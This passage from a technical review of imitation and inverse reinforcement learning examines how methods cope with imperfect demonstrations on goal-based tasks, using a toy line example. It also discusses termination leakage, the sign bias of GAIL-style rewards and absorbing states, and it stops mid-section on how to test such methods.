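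A difference in a method's scores on the two data sets would therefore reflect both the harm from worse behaviour and the benefit of wider coverage. The timing of the mistakes also changes, which can matter even when their number stays the same. Suppose 10% of an expert's steps on the line are wrong in the long run. The expert reaches the goal in 89% of episodes if its mistakes are independent, but in 81% if they come two steps at a time, because it has enough time to recover from one wrong step but not from two in a row.

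A cleaner comparison adds a known kind of noise to one expert's actions. Experiments with Cago, a method that uses demonstrations as intermediate goals, did this on two goal-based tasks. Random actions helped on one task and hurt slightly on the other. However, Cago can learn which recorded detours to skip by practising in the environment, while a clone that learns only from the recorded actions cannot.

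## Methods that allow for imperfect experts

A learner that sees only demonstrations can't correct the expert's mistakes unless it assumes something about them. If an expert on the line steps left in cell 1, the record doesn't show whether this was a slip, a habit or a preference. Methods for imperfect experts may assume that mistakes are rarer than correct actions, that added noise makes behaviour worse, that mistakes look unusual, or that the outcome reveals them. Each assumption can be wrong when a task rewards only success, because a mistake may then have no effect on the reward or make the whole episode fail.

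### Most of the expert's actions are right

VLB-IRL, the method behind the claim about noisy experts, belongs here. Gui and Doshi give each recorded step a yes-or-no variable $O_t$, which is 1 if the action was optimal. They assume that the state and action determine the distribution of the reward $r_t$, and that optimality depends only on the reward:

$$p(O_t \mid s_t,a_t) = \int p(O_t \mid r_t)\,p(r_t \mid s_t,a_t)\,dr_t$$

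The log-probability of a recorded trajectory is then

$$\log p(\tau) = \log p(s_1) + \sum_t \log \sum_{O_t} p(O_t \mid s_t,a_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\,p(a_t)$$

Next, they introduce a second estimate of optimality, $q(O_t \mid r_t)$, which depends on the reward, and multiply and divide by it inside the sum. The sum becomes an average over $q$. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality),

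$$\log p(\tau) \ge \log p(s_1) + \sum_t \Big[-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) + \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t) + \log p(a_t)\Big]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{O} q \log (q/p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two estimates agree. Only this term contains the reward, so maximising the bound means choosing a reward that makes $q$ and $p$ agree.

This doesn't make the demonstrations more probable. The probabilities of $O_t = 1$ and $O_t = 0$ add up to 1, so $O_t$ drops out of the second formula, and $\log p(\tau)$ doesn't depend on the reward. The gap between the log-probability and its bound is exactly the sum of the divergences, and a better reward only narrows that gap. Everything the reward captures about the expert must therefore come from $p$.

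Gui and Doshi estimate $p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t)$ with a classifier $C(s,a)$ that tells the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, as GAIL's discriminator does. For the other estimate, they use

$$q(O_t = 1 \mid r_t) = \sigma\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $V$ is the learner's current estimate of each state's value. The value terms are there because a good action may earn little immediate reward. In each round, the learner collects trajectories, the classifier trains on them, the reward network adjusts to reduce the divergence, and the policy trains on the new reward.

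(The printed objective differs from these definitions. It puts the exponential of the advantage inside $\sigma$, which would keep $q$ above 0.5 for every action. It also adds the variance of the reward, although the paper's own error bound grows with that variance, so the objective should subtract it. Both may be misprints.)

If the reward network can match the classifier exactly, solving $q = C$ gives

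$$r(s,a) = \log\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} + V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

The first term is AIRL's formula for the learner's reward. For a fixed $V$, the rest is potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the action gaps. A perfectly fitted VLB-IRL reward therefore favours the same actions as AIRL's formula with the same classifier.

Gui and Doshi attribute their method's robustness partly to the direction of the divergence. They use the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, which tends to focus on the peaks (modes) of a distribution, whereas the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, tends to cover the whole distribution.

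Suppose an expert driver steers at 0 degrees 90% of the time and at 10 degrees, by mistake, the rest of the time, with a standard deviation of 1 degree around each. Fitting a single bell curve with the forward divergence gives a centre of 1 degree and a standard deviation of 3.2 degrees. The reverse divergence heavily penalises a curve that covers the empty middle, so a good fit must sit on one of the peaks. The divergence is then about $-\log$ of that peak's share, which is 0.11 for the correct peak and 2.3 for the mistaken one, so the best fit sits on the correct peak and ignores the mistakes.

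If the mistakes made up 60% of the data, however, fitting the curve to the mistaken peak would give a divergence of 0.51, while fitting it to the correct peak would give 0.92. The fitted curve would therefore miss the correct actions. Mode-seeking removes errors only when they are less common than the correct actions.

This argument also probably does not apply to VLB-IRL, because its divergence compares two yes-or-no probabilities for one state-action pair, so there are no peaks to choose from. If the reward network can match the classifier, the forward and reverse divergences have the same solution. They differ only when the network has to give one estimate to several pairs that the classifier scores differently. The forward divergence then averages the scores, while the reverse divergence averages their log-odds. For nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.0001, the forward estimate is 0.81 and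 the reverse estimate is 0.74, so the reverse divergence is more sensitive to the outlier.

The classifier can't identify slips either, because every recorded action has the label "expert". If the expert on the line sometimes steps left and the learner never does, the best classifier gives that step a score of 1, and VLB-IRL treats the step as certainly optimal. None of Gui and Doshi's comparisons changes only the divergence, so they don't show whether the reverse divergence contributed to VLB-IRL's better results on the assistive tasks.

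An expert that follows a goal-only reward may not satisfy the assumption anyway. When a goal with a reward of 1 was 50 steps away, the noisy expert in the earlier example chose the right direction only 53% of the time. If most episodes fail, failure will also be the main pattern in the data.

### More added noise means a worse result

If nobody can say which demonstrations are good, one can still make them worse on purpose and see what changes. D-REX, a method by Brown, Goo and Niekum, is based on this idea. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, describe it as follows:

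1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations.
2. Replace a share $\eta$ of its actions with random ones, and record trajectories for several values of $\eta$.
3. Rank each trajectory above those with more noise.
4. Train a reward network so that the higher-ranked trajectory of each pair has the higher total reward.
5. Train a new policy on that reward.

Step 4 minimises $-\log\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$ for each pair, where $R_i$ is the total reward of the less noisy trajectory and $R_j$ that of the noisier one. The reward network learns to give less noisy trajectories higher reward, and it extrapolates this trend to behaviour even further from the noisy trajectories. That behaviour may be better than the demonstrator's, so the new policy can outperform the demonstrator.

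Chen and colleagues object that this loss uses only the order of the noise levels. They prove that for three trajectories, it places the middle one's total reward exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore give the same total rewards as 0%, 50% and 100%, although 1% noise usually does little harm.

In tests of trained agents on five Atari games and five simulated control tasks, performance followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased. The curve's position and steepness depended on the task. Fitted curves of this kind explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

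Their method, SSRR, estimates the curve. It first runs AIRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. It then trains a new reward network so that each trajectory's total reward equals the curve's value at its noise level. To make the rough reward more reliable on noisy trajectories, Chen and colleagues also added noise to the learner during AIRL's training, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL.

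They tested SSRR on three locomotion tasks with one, four and ten poor demonstrations. The table gives the correlation between learned and true reward, and the true return of policies trained on the learned rewards. The third column shows the results of applying D-REX's ranking to trajectories from Noisy-AIRL.

| Task | Correlation, D-REX | Correlation, D-REX on Noisy-AIRL data | Correlation, SSRR | Demonstrations' return | D-REX policy's return | SSRR policy's return |
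|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

SSRR's policies earned 2.6 to 3.4 times as much reward as the demonstrators. On Hopper, most of the gain in correlation came from the better trajectories, since D-REX's ranking did nearly as well with them. For the policy comparison, the researchers trained each method's policy on whichever of its five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward. A user who needs IRL doesn't have the true reward to select with, so the returns are probably optimistic for both methods.

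SSRR also learned a topspin table-tennis stroke on a real Sawyer arm from five weak demonstrations. Its stroke succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL's. The successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's.

Huo, Wang and Xu, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (2023), correct D-REX's loss in another way, by accounting for how far apart two noise levels are. They trace the demonstrator's errors to misjudged rewards. If the demonstrator misjudges each action's value by a random error from a Gumbel distribution and picks the action that seems best, its choices follow the Boltzmann model. Such a demonstrator errs most where actions differ little in value, which can be nearly everywhere under a goal-only reward.

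### Testing the noise ranking on the line

A random action on the line goes left half the time, so replacing 20% of actions with random ones causes a wrong move on 10% of steps, and replacing 60% causes one on 30%. A policy that otherwise goes straight to the goal succeeds in 89% of episodes when 20% of its actions are replaced and 44% when 60% are.

If we compare one episode from each noise level, only the less noisy episode succeeds in 50% of pairs, and only the noisier one succeeds in 5%. The other 45% are ties, because both succeed or both fail. A person who labelled episodes by outcome couldn't rank the ties, but D-REX can, because it ranks episodes by noise level, which the programmer set.

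The ranking therefore contains information that the outcomes don't. At the lower noise level, 26% of successes include a detour, compared with 46% at the higher level, so the learned reward will tend to favour direct routes. This preference is often useful, but it comes from the added noise and isn't evidence of what the expert wanted. It would appear even if the true reward were undiscounted and given only on arrival, in which case direct routes and detours would have the same return.

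The line also shows the advantage of SSRR's curve. If the goal is 20 cells away and the episode lasts 30 steps, slip rates of 10%, 30% and 40% give success rates of 93%, 8% and less than 1%. Raising the slip rate from 10% to 30% ruins the policy, but raising it again to 40% makes little difference because the policy already rarely succeeds. D-REX's loss would space the three levels evenly, whereas SSRR's fitted curve can flatten out.

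Both methods work only if adding noise makes the demonstrator perform worse. On the original line, the expert that always turns back at cell 3 never reaches the goal. If it slips on 10% of steps, it sometimes enters cell 4 by accident and succeeds in 15% of episodes. If it slips on 30% of steps, it succeeds in 22%. D-REX would rank these policies in exactly the wrong order and learn to reward turning back. SSRR would probably make the same mistake, because AIRL's rough reward is high for whatever the demonstrator did.

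On dense-reward locomotion tasks, even a poor demonstrator usually moves forward, and random actions slow it down. A demonstrator that repeatedly fails at a goal-based task has no success for random actions to reduce. The Assistive Gym bathing experts probably failed in most episodes, so they may be closer to this case than to the hopper.

### Mistakes stand out from good behaviour

When some demonstrators are better than others, a learner can give the better ones more weight. *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2020) assumes that all demonstrators intend the same good actions but execute them with random error. The recorded action is $u_t = a_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $a_t$ is the intended action and $\varepsilon_t$ is drawn from a normal distribution whose width depends on the demonstrator.

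VILD learns the reward behind the intended actions together with the size of each demonstrator's errors, and trains more often on data from demonstrators with small errors. It doesn't need labels for which demonstrators are good or bad. But a demonstrator that always makes the same mistake looks unreliable only if the others act differently. If they all wrongly turn back at the same cell, their errors appear to be zero.

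Other methods repair the data before a learner uses it. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) do this in two stages in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*. The first stage looks for outliers among the recorded states and, separately, among the recorded actions. An auto-encoder compresses each state or action, and a test called the local outlier factor compares the density of data around it with the density around its neighbours. This is meant to avoid discarding rare but essential actions, such as closing the gripper. The method treats the most normal-looking half of the states and half of the actions as reliable.

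The second stage uses diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise in small steps. One model restores a suspect state from its trusted action, and the other restores a suspect action from its trusted state. Two other networks estimate how noisy each suspect record is, so that the models don't alter it more than necessary. If both the state and the action are suspect, the method discards the pair. An ordinary imitation learner then trains on the repaired data.

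In the experiments, the researchers added random noise to 20% of the states and, independently, 20% of the actions in demonstrations from trained agents. For the simulated hand, they raised both shares to 40%. The table gives the success rates of plain cloning.

| Task | Noisy data | Repaired data |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 44% | 91% |
| Push an object | 68% | 80% |
| Turn a block in the hand | 46% | 52% |

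The pick-up success rate depended strongly on the share of records the method treated as reliable. It was 54% when that share was 90%, 91% at 50%, 33% at 40% and 3% at 30%. A user without a simulator to test in would have to guess the right share.

This noise also differs from an expert's mistakes. Chen and colleagues changed the record afterwards, so the next state still followed from the action the expert really took. An expert that slips on the line moves to a different cell and continues from there. Each state in the detour is ordinary and each action matches its consequences, so an outlier test has little to detect. These results support using the method for faulty sensors, but they don't show that it can correct a wandering or failing expert.

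*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the quality of an action in a short written critique instead of a single number, such as a weight or an outlier score. Hand-written rules turn measurements such as the distance to an object into a critique that gives the stage of the task, whether the action is good, and how to correct the movement. A small language model learns to produce these critiques from any state and action.

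The policy then trains on a small set of expert demonstrations with the usual cloning loss plus a penalty. The penalty applies when the language model assigns a lower probability to the expert's critique for the policy's action than for the expert's action. The larger set of mixed demonstrations therefore affects the policy through the language model, without the policy having to copy them.

The next table compares the success rates of this method, plain cloning and two weighting methods, DWBC and DemoDICE. DWBC weights each action by how much it resembles the expert's, and DemoDICE favours states and actions that the expert visits often.

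| Method | Put a lid on a box | Sweep a block | Push two blocks | Relocate a ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, expert data only | 55% | 76% | 34% | 71% |
| DWBC | 65% | 66% | 26% | 48% |
| DemoDICE | 82% | 68% | 4% | 65% |
| Language critiques | 80% | 90% | 47% | 71% |
| Same critiques as categories | 82% | 85% | 40% | 67% |

Both weighting methods helped on the lid task but did worse than plain cloning on the other three. DemoDICE almost always failed at pushing both blocks to their targets, a task with several valid strategies. Yang and colleagues suggest that favouring expert-like behaviour can be brittle in such cases.

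The last row shows that much of the critiques' benefit doesn't depend on language. When the researchers replaced the text with categories that carry the same information, the policy did almost as well overall and slightly better on the lid task. Accuracy mattered more, since randomly shuffling the critiques reduced success on the lid task to 56%, about the same as plain cloning. Critiques from OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model, gave 55%, and they agreed with the rules on whether an action was good in only 46% of cases.

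So the method works well if someone can write rules for recognising good actions. Writing such rules is close to writing a dense reward, which learning from demonstrations was meant to avoid.

### Using time and failed episodes

The methods so far don't require knowing whether an episode succeeded. This is easy to check in many goal-based tasks, and *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to learn a dense reward. The method is based on the idea that an episode's last states reveal the most about why it succeeded or failed. These states are probably close to the goal if the episode succeeded, but if it failed, they may be traps, states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. For example, a robot may have pushed an object off the table.

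Each state gets a label whose size depends on when it occurred:

$$w(t) = 1 - (1 - p_t)^t, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}$$

Here $p_t$ is the assumed chance that the agent enters the goal or a trap at step $t$ if it hasn't done so already, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the weight rises towards the end. The label is $+w(t)$ in a successful episode and $-w(t)$ in a failed one. A reward network learns to predict these labels, and a TD3 agent trains on its predictions. The agent's new episodes, both successes and failures, join the data for the next round, so the initial demonstrations need not include failures.

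On the six-step line with $\alpha = 1$, the weights after each step are 0.004, 0.03, 0.14, 0.44, 0.90 and 1. For an expert that slips one time in ten, the average label is −0.04 in cell 1, 0.01 in cell 2, 0.29 in cell 3 and 0.80 in cell 4. These labels give a reward that increases towards the goal, even though the original reward depends only on arrival and the data contain slips and failures.

The formula can also give harmless states a negative label. If two slips leave the expert in cell 2 when time runs out, cell 2 is labeled −1, although it lies on the direct route to the goal. In the preprint, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) assumed that every failed episode ends in a trap. In the published version, they claim only that the last state is more likely to be a trap than a random state from the same episode. This is reasonable when failures are irreversible, but less so when the agent was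 just slow.

The researchers compared TW-CRL with six other methods on eight tasks, including two mazes with traps and two tasks for a simulated Panda arm. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| Task | TW-CRL | GAIL | AIRL | Best of the six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze without traps | 273 | 139 | 208 | 208 |
| First maze with traps | 253 | 159 | 160 | 196 |
| Second maze with traps | 201 | 114 | 49 | 114 |
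| Reach a point | −6.0 | −46.5 | −10.8 | −6.0 |
| Push an object | −35 | −99 | −97 | −76 |

TW-CRL was clearly ahead on four of these tasks and tied for first on reaching. In the first maze with traps, it also found a shortcut that none of the 35 demonstrations had used. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small weights at the start of an episode, which neither reward nor penalise the agent for its early route. These small weights should also keep the reward from favouring early detours.

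However, TW-CRL requires information about which of the learner's own episodes succeeded. GAIL and AIRL don't use this information, which may explain part of TW-CRL's advantage. The initial demonstrations were all successful, so the experiments test how well TW-CRL learns from the learner's failures, not from an expert's.

In the trap mazes, replacing the time weights with constant labels of +1 and −1 slowed learning and lowered the final return, especially in the second maze. Using only successful or only failed episodes also slowed learning and lowered returns slightly, but both versions still beat TD3 without demonstrations.

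### Keeping only the successes

A simpler way to use the outcome is to discard failed episodes and clone the rest. In robotics, a program or a person checks the final state, for instance whether the drawer is open. Developers of language models do the same with reasoning traces, the worked solutions that a model writes before its answer. They have the model make many attempts at a problem with a known answer, keep the solutions that end in the right answer, and train the model on those.

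The following table shows the effect on demonstrations from an expert that slips one time in ten on the line.

| | All episodes | Successful episodes only |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11% | 0% |
| Successes with a detour | 24% | 26% |
| Direct successes | 66% | 74% |
| Steps in the wrong direction, before arrival | 10% | 5.8% |

The filter removes all the failures but keeps every successful detour, so detours make up a slightly larger share of what remains. It also removes some slips, since an episode with two slips runs out of time. A clone that copies the filtered frequencies in each cell reaches the goal in 96% of episodes, up from the expert's 89%.

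This improvement depends on the time limit. With unlimited time, the slipping expert would eventually succeed in every episode, and the filter would remove nothing. The filter also keeps every episode from the optimal expert that tosses a coin whenever it has time to spare, although 94% of them contain a detour. The person who goes back from cell 1 to check a door also passes the filter every time, so a clone without memory would still fail in a quarter of its episodes.

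Reasoning traces can contain similar detours, such as an abandoned approach or an error that the model later corrects. Checking only the final answer doesn't filter out these detours, and it can also let through lucky guesses. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of four-option questions with sound reasoning and guesses the rest. A quarter of the guesses are right, so 70% of its solutions pass, and one in seven of the passing solutions is a guess.

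Removing detours requires a judgement about each step. Yang and colleagues filtered robot data that mixed expert and poor demonstrations, keeping only sequences in which their rules approved a minimum number of actions in a row. For sweeping a block, raising this minimum from 2 to 10 increased the share of expert data from 23% to 84% and the success rate of plain cloning from 53% to 95%. With the strictest filter, plain cloning did better than cloning with language critiques, which reached 88%. On the lid task, the critiques still helped, raising the success rate from 85% to 94%.

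On the line, a rule that accepts only steps to the right would remove every detour. But in a maze where the path leads away from the goal, a similar rule based on straight-line distance would reject the correct steps.

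## When reaching the goal ends the episode

Filtering demonstrations by outcome requires a record of which episodes succeeded. If an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, its length serves as that record, and a learner can benefit from it even if nobody meant to provide it.

### How the ending gives the reward away

Suppose the line task ends when the agent enters cell 4, or after six steps if it never gets there. A learner with no information about the goal might give every step the same reward. The table compares the undiscounted returns in this version with those in the original task, where the agent waits in cell 4 and every episode lasts six steps.

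| Reward on every step | Arrives after four steps | Arrives after six steps | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, episode ends at the goal | −4 | −6 | −6 |
| +1, episode ends at the goal | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| −1, always six steps | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| +1, always six steps | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a reward of −1 per step, the agent does best by going straight to the goal, because only arriving stops the penalties. With +1 per step, the direct route is the worst choice, and the agent learns to stay away from the goal. It loses nothing by arriving on the last step, but only 4 of the 60 action sequences that last all six steps end at the goal.

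The size of the reward doesn't matter here, so a learner solves the task if it gets the sign right. This is termination leakage, where the rule for ending an episode reveals part of the reward. In the original task, a constant reward gives the agent no reason to prefer any route over another.

In locomotion, the useful constant reward is positive instead of negative. Hopper's episode ends when the robot falls, so at +1 per step it earns 1,000 for staying up the whole time and 50 for falling after 50 steps. Any positive constant favours staying up, while a negative one would favour falling immediately. *HuMBLE* (2026), on humanoid locomotion, includes a constant positive reward on every step to discourage early endings.

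The documentation for imitation, a software library for reward and imitation learning, warns about the leak. MountainCar ends in success when the car reaches the flag, and CartPole ends in failure when the pole falls over, so a learner can solve either task by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward".

### The sign bias of discriminator rewards

In some methods, the reward's formula fixes its sign before any training. GAIL's usual reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is positive for every discriminator output $D$ between 0 and 1, while the alternative, $\log D$, is always negative. An untrained discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere gives a constant reward of 0.69 with the first formula and −0.69 with the second.

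A well-trained discriminator doesn't necessarily remove this bias. Suppose the expert on the line goes straight to the goal, while the learner turns back once from cell 1 and arrives on the sixth step. The step right from cell 0 makes up a quarter of the expert's actions and a third of the learner's, so the best discriminator gives it $D = 0.43$. It gives the other three steps right 0.6 each and the step left 0. GAIL's returns for the two routes are then

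$$R_{\text{direct}} = 0.56 + 3(0.92) \approx 3.31, \qquad R_{\text{detour}} = 2(0.56) + 0 + 3(0.92) \approx 3.87$$

The detour earns more than the expert's route because the agent twice collects the reward for leaving cell 0, and the wrong step carries no penalty.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave a similar three-state example in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They noted that AIRL's formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative but tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily tells the learner from the expert. The learner may then end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

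### Evidence from locomotion

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the bias by fixing an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5 and training a Hopper agent on GAIL's positive reward. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it earned about 1,000 per episode, roughly a third of the expert's return and more than a policy trained by behavioral cloning. Standing still earns about as much, so the agent may have learned only to stay upright.

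The bias can also differ between implementations of the same method. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task, where longer episodes are better, but did worse than a random policy in the second, where shorter ones are better. A third implementation had the opposite bias.

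IQ-Learn has a related problem because it assigns a value of zero to everything after an episode ends. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found that one version of IQ-Learn performed poorly on Hopper and Walker2d, where robots often fall, and suspected that it didn't penalise falling enough.

Termination leakage may also help explain Gui and Doshi's results. If they kept the standard termination rules, episodes of Hopper, Walker2d and Ant ended when the robot fell, which would have helped methods that favour long episodes. Assistive Gym's episodes always last 200 steps, so those methods would have lost this advantage on the assistive tasks, even with clean demonstrations. Termination leakage can't explain the whole difference, because HalfCheetah's episodes also have a fixed length, and GAIL still earned 91% of the noisy expert's return there.

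### Evidence from tasks that end at a goal

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compared rewards of different signs on five small grid tasks. Two of these are Empty, where the agent walks to a goal, and DoorKey, where it first has to find a key and unlock a door. In both, an episode ends early only if the agent succeeds.

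The other three tasks can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only opening the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door always ends the episode. In DistShift, the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava.

The table shows success rates over 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. The constant rewards use no demonstrations. DAC (Discriminator-Actor-Critic) is Kostrikov and colleagues' method for correcting the bias.

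| Reward or method | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant 0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\log D$ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

GAIL's positive reward almost never worked, even with 1,000 demonstrations, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. With a constant negative reward and no demonstrations, the agent solved Empty every time but succeeded in only a quarter of DoorKey episodes. A negative reward makes ending the episode worthwhile, but the agent still has to find the key, the door and the goal.

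A negative constant can also fail when there is a quicker way to end the episode. If entering cell −2 on the line ended the episode too, an agent with a reward of −1 per step would go there for a return of −2 instead of −4 at the goal. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues observed that the agent ran to the nearest door, which is red one time in four. (They give its success rate as 25% in the text and 38% in their table.)

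Jena and colleagues recommend AIRL's formula, which they call neutral because it can be positive or negative. It had the highest success rate on all three tasks that can end in failure, but $\log D$ was close behind on GoToDoor. With only three training runs, small differences between the two are weak evidence that one is better.

Amanda Dsouza's blog post *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (2022) reports similar experiments with camera images. She removed the demonstrations from the discriminator's training and used $\log D$ as the reward. The agent quickly learned several goal-reaching tasks on which a version of GAIL with demonstrations failed. It didn't learn a task with lava, where ending the episode quickly can mean failing. The constant rewards she tried didn't work, so the reward's sign may not fully explain her agent's success.

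### Absorbing states

The usual correction is to give the learner a reward for what happens after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves. A flag in the state is 1 there and 0 everywhere else, and all the other measurements are zero. The discriminator learns a reward $r_{\text{end}}$ for this state from the expert's and the learner's data. If the last real step earns $r_{\text{last}}$, the return from that step onwards is

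$$r_{\text{last}} + (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots)\,r_{\text{end}} = r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\text{end}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the absorbing state contributes 99 times its per-step reward to the return. On the line, the direct expert spends the last two of six steps in this state, while the learner that takes a detour never reaches it in six steps. The discriminator therefore gives the absorbing state a high reward, and the detour no longer increases the learner's return. In Hopper, an expert that never falls has no absorbing states in its data, so a learner that falls to escape the negative rewards of $\log D$ would keep receiving large penalties after the fall.

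DAC combines this correction with TD3, which reuses old experience, and this cut the number of simulated steps by a factor of about 10 on average. Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on two goal-based tasks, in which a simulated Kuka arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another. People gave 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. GAIL's positive reward without absorbing states failed completely, while DAC learned quickly despite the noisy human data. But the published DAC algorithm also uses AIRL's formula, so the absorbing states may not explain all of the improvement.

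Orsini and colleagues confirmed the correction's effect on locomotion and pen turning, where GAIL's positive reward lost its advantage once they added absorbing states.

On GoToDoor, however, DAC's success rate was only 26%, about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the absorbing state, which looks the same whether the agent opened the right door or the wrong one. A high reward for reaching that state can outweigh the discriminator's lower reward for the last action. They tested their own version of DAC, which didn't reuse old experience, so the original might have done better.

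The developers of the imitation library object more fundamentally that absorbing states let all algorithms exploit the leaked information equally but don't remove it. On the line, a programmer had to decide to end the episode at cell 4. With an absorbing state, the discriminator only needs to detect that the expert's episodes end with the flag set, without learning which cell matters. The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but a good score can still depend on the programmer's knowledge of the goal.

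### Fixed-length episodes and their costs

The library's developers recommend testing only on episodes of fixed length. By default, training GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length raises an error. Behaviour cloning is exempt because it learns from individual steps. A companion project, seals, provides fixed-length versions of common locomotion tasks and other tasks such as CartPole.

Making every episode the same length removes the effect of a constant reward, but it doesn't always hide the goal. The original line still holds the agent in cell 4, so a learner could identify the goal because movement stops there. TW-CRL (Li et al.) uses the same convention, keeping an agent that reaches the goal there until the episode ends. Removing this clue would require letting the agent leave the goal. The expert would then also have to demonstrate staying there, which is a different task.

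Fixed-length episodes also slow down training. If the Hopper robot falls after 50 steps early in training and can't get up, it spends the remaining 95% of a 1,000-step episode on the ground. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to copy recorded movements, ends episodes early to avoid collecting such data. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) reports that early termination significantly improved training on all three tasks it tested.

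Extra steps after the agent reaches the goal can be confusing as well as wasteful. Dsouza points out that the best action is then unclear. In cell 4, the expert's choice between left and right has no effect, but a discriminator that sees actions might still learn to reward one of them.

The developer must also decide whether the time limit is part of the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes tasks that really last a fixed time from tasks without a deadline, where the limit is only there to vary the training data. The six-step limit on the line is a real deadline, so the agent needs to know how many steps are left. In a task without a deadline, the learner shouldn't treat running out of time as the end of all future reward.

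### When a task really does end on success

Many real tasks end when the agent succeeds. A robot that puts a phone on charge has nothing left to do once the phone is charging, and it can often detect this. Forcing it to continue for a fixed time would make the test less realistic. If the robot will also have this success signal in deployment, a developer can reasonably treat the signal as part of the task. The results then measure how well a method learns from demonstrations and the success signal together.

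The library's developers accept variable-length episodes for studying the bias itself and for checking that software runs. They also accept them when the ending is trivial compared with the behaviour to be learned, as when a robot must solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls over. Even then, they want researchers to disclose the leak prominently.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) explicitly uses termination as a failure signal in goal-reaching tasks. Its method learns from the states an agent later visits, so if failures cut some episodes short, the remaining data make risky behaviour look better than it is. The method corrects for this by estimating how much of the agent's future a failure would remove, which improved both survival and success at reaching goals.

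Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, tested how much a success signal helps on difficult manipulation tasks. They started with pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, and used the simulator's success signal to trigger an absorbing state. Their method learned a dense reward from demonstrations, scoring actions higher when a cloned policy assigned them higher probability. Because positive rewards could encourage the robot to delay finishing, they shifted the learned reward so that it was always negative.

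On five of the six simulated tasks, the competing methods received a constant −1 per step. Scherer and colleagues measured how much success each method missed during training, from 0 for a robot that always succeeded to 5 for one that never did. On a threading task, their method scored 1.04. A close competitor with the same cloned policy and demonstrations scored 4.83 with the constant reward, so knowing that the reward should be negative was far from enough on this task.

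On the easier mug-cleanup task, ResFit, another method with the constant reward, scored 0.73, beating the 1.06 of the paper's own method (lower is better). A good result on that task is therefore weak evidence that a method can infer a useful reward, even though ending the episode on success is a realistic part of the task.

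## How to test a reward-inference method on goal-based tasks

A robot that succeeds after learning from demonstrations may have inferred a good reward, or it may only have copied the expert's movements well enough. Its success rate can't show which. Anyone who tests a reward-inference method has to answer three questions that a single score often merges:

- Does the policy that comes out of the method succeed?
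- Does a fresh policy succeed if it learns from nothing but the inferred reward?
- Does a fresh policy still succeed with a new starting state, a new goal or new dynamics?

### When the policy succeeds but the reward fails

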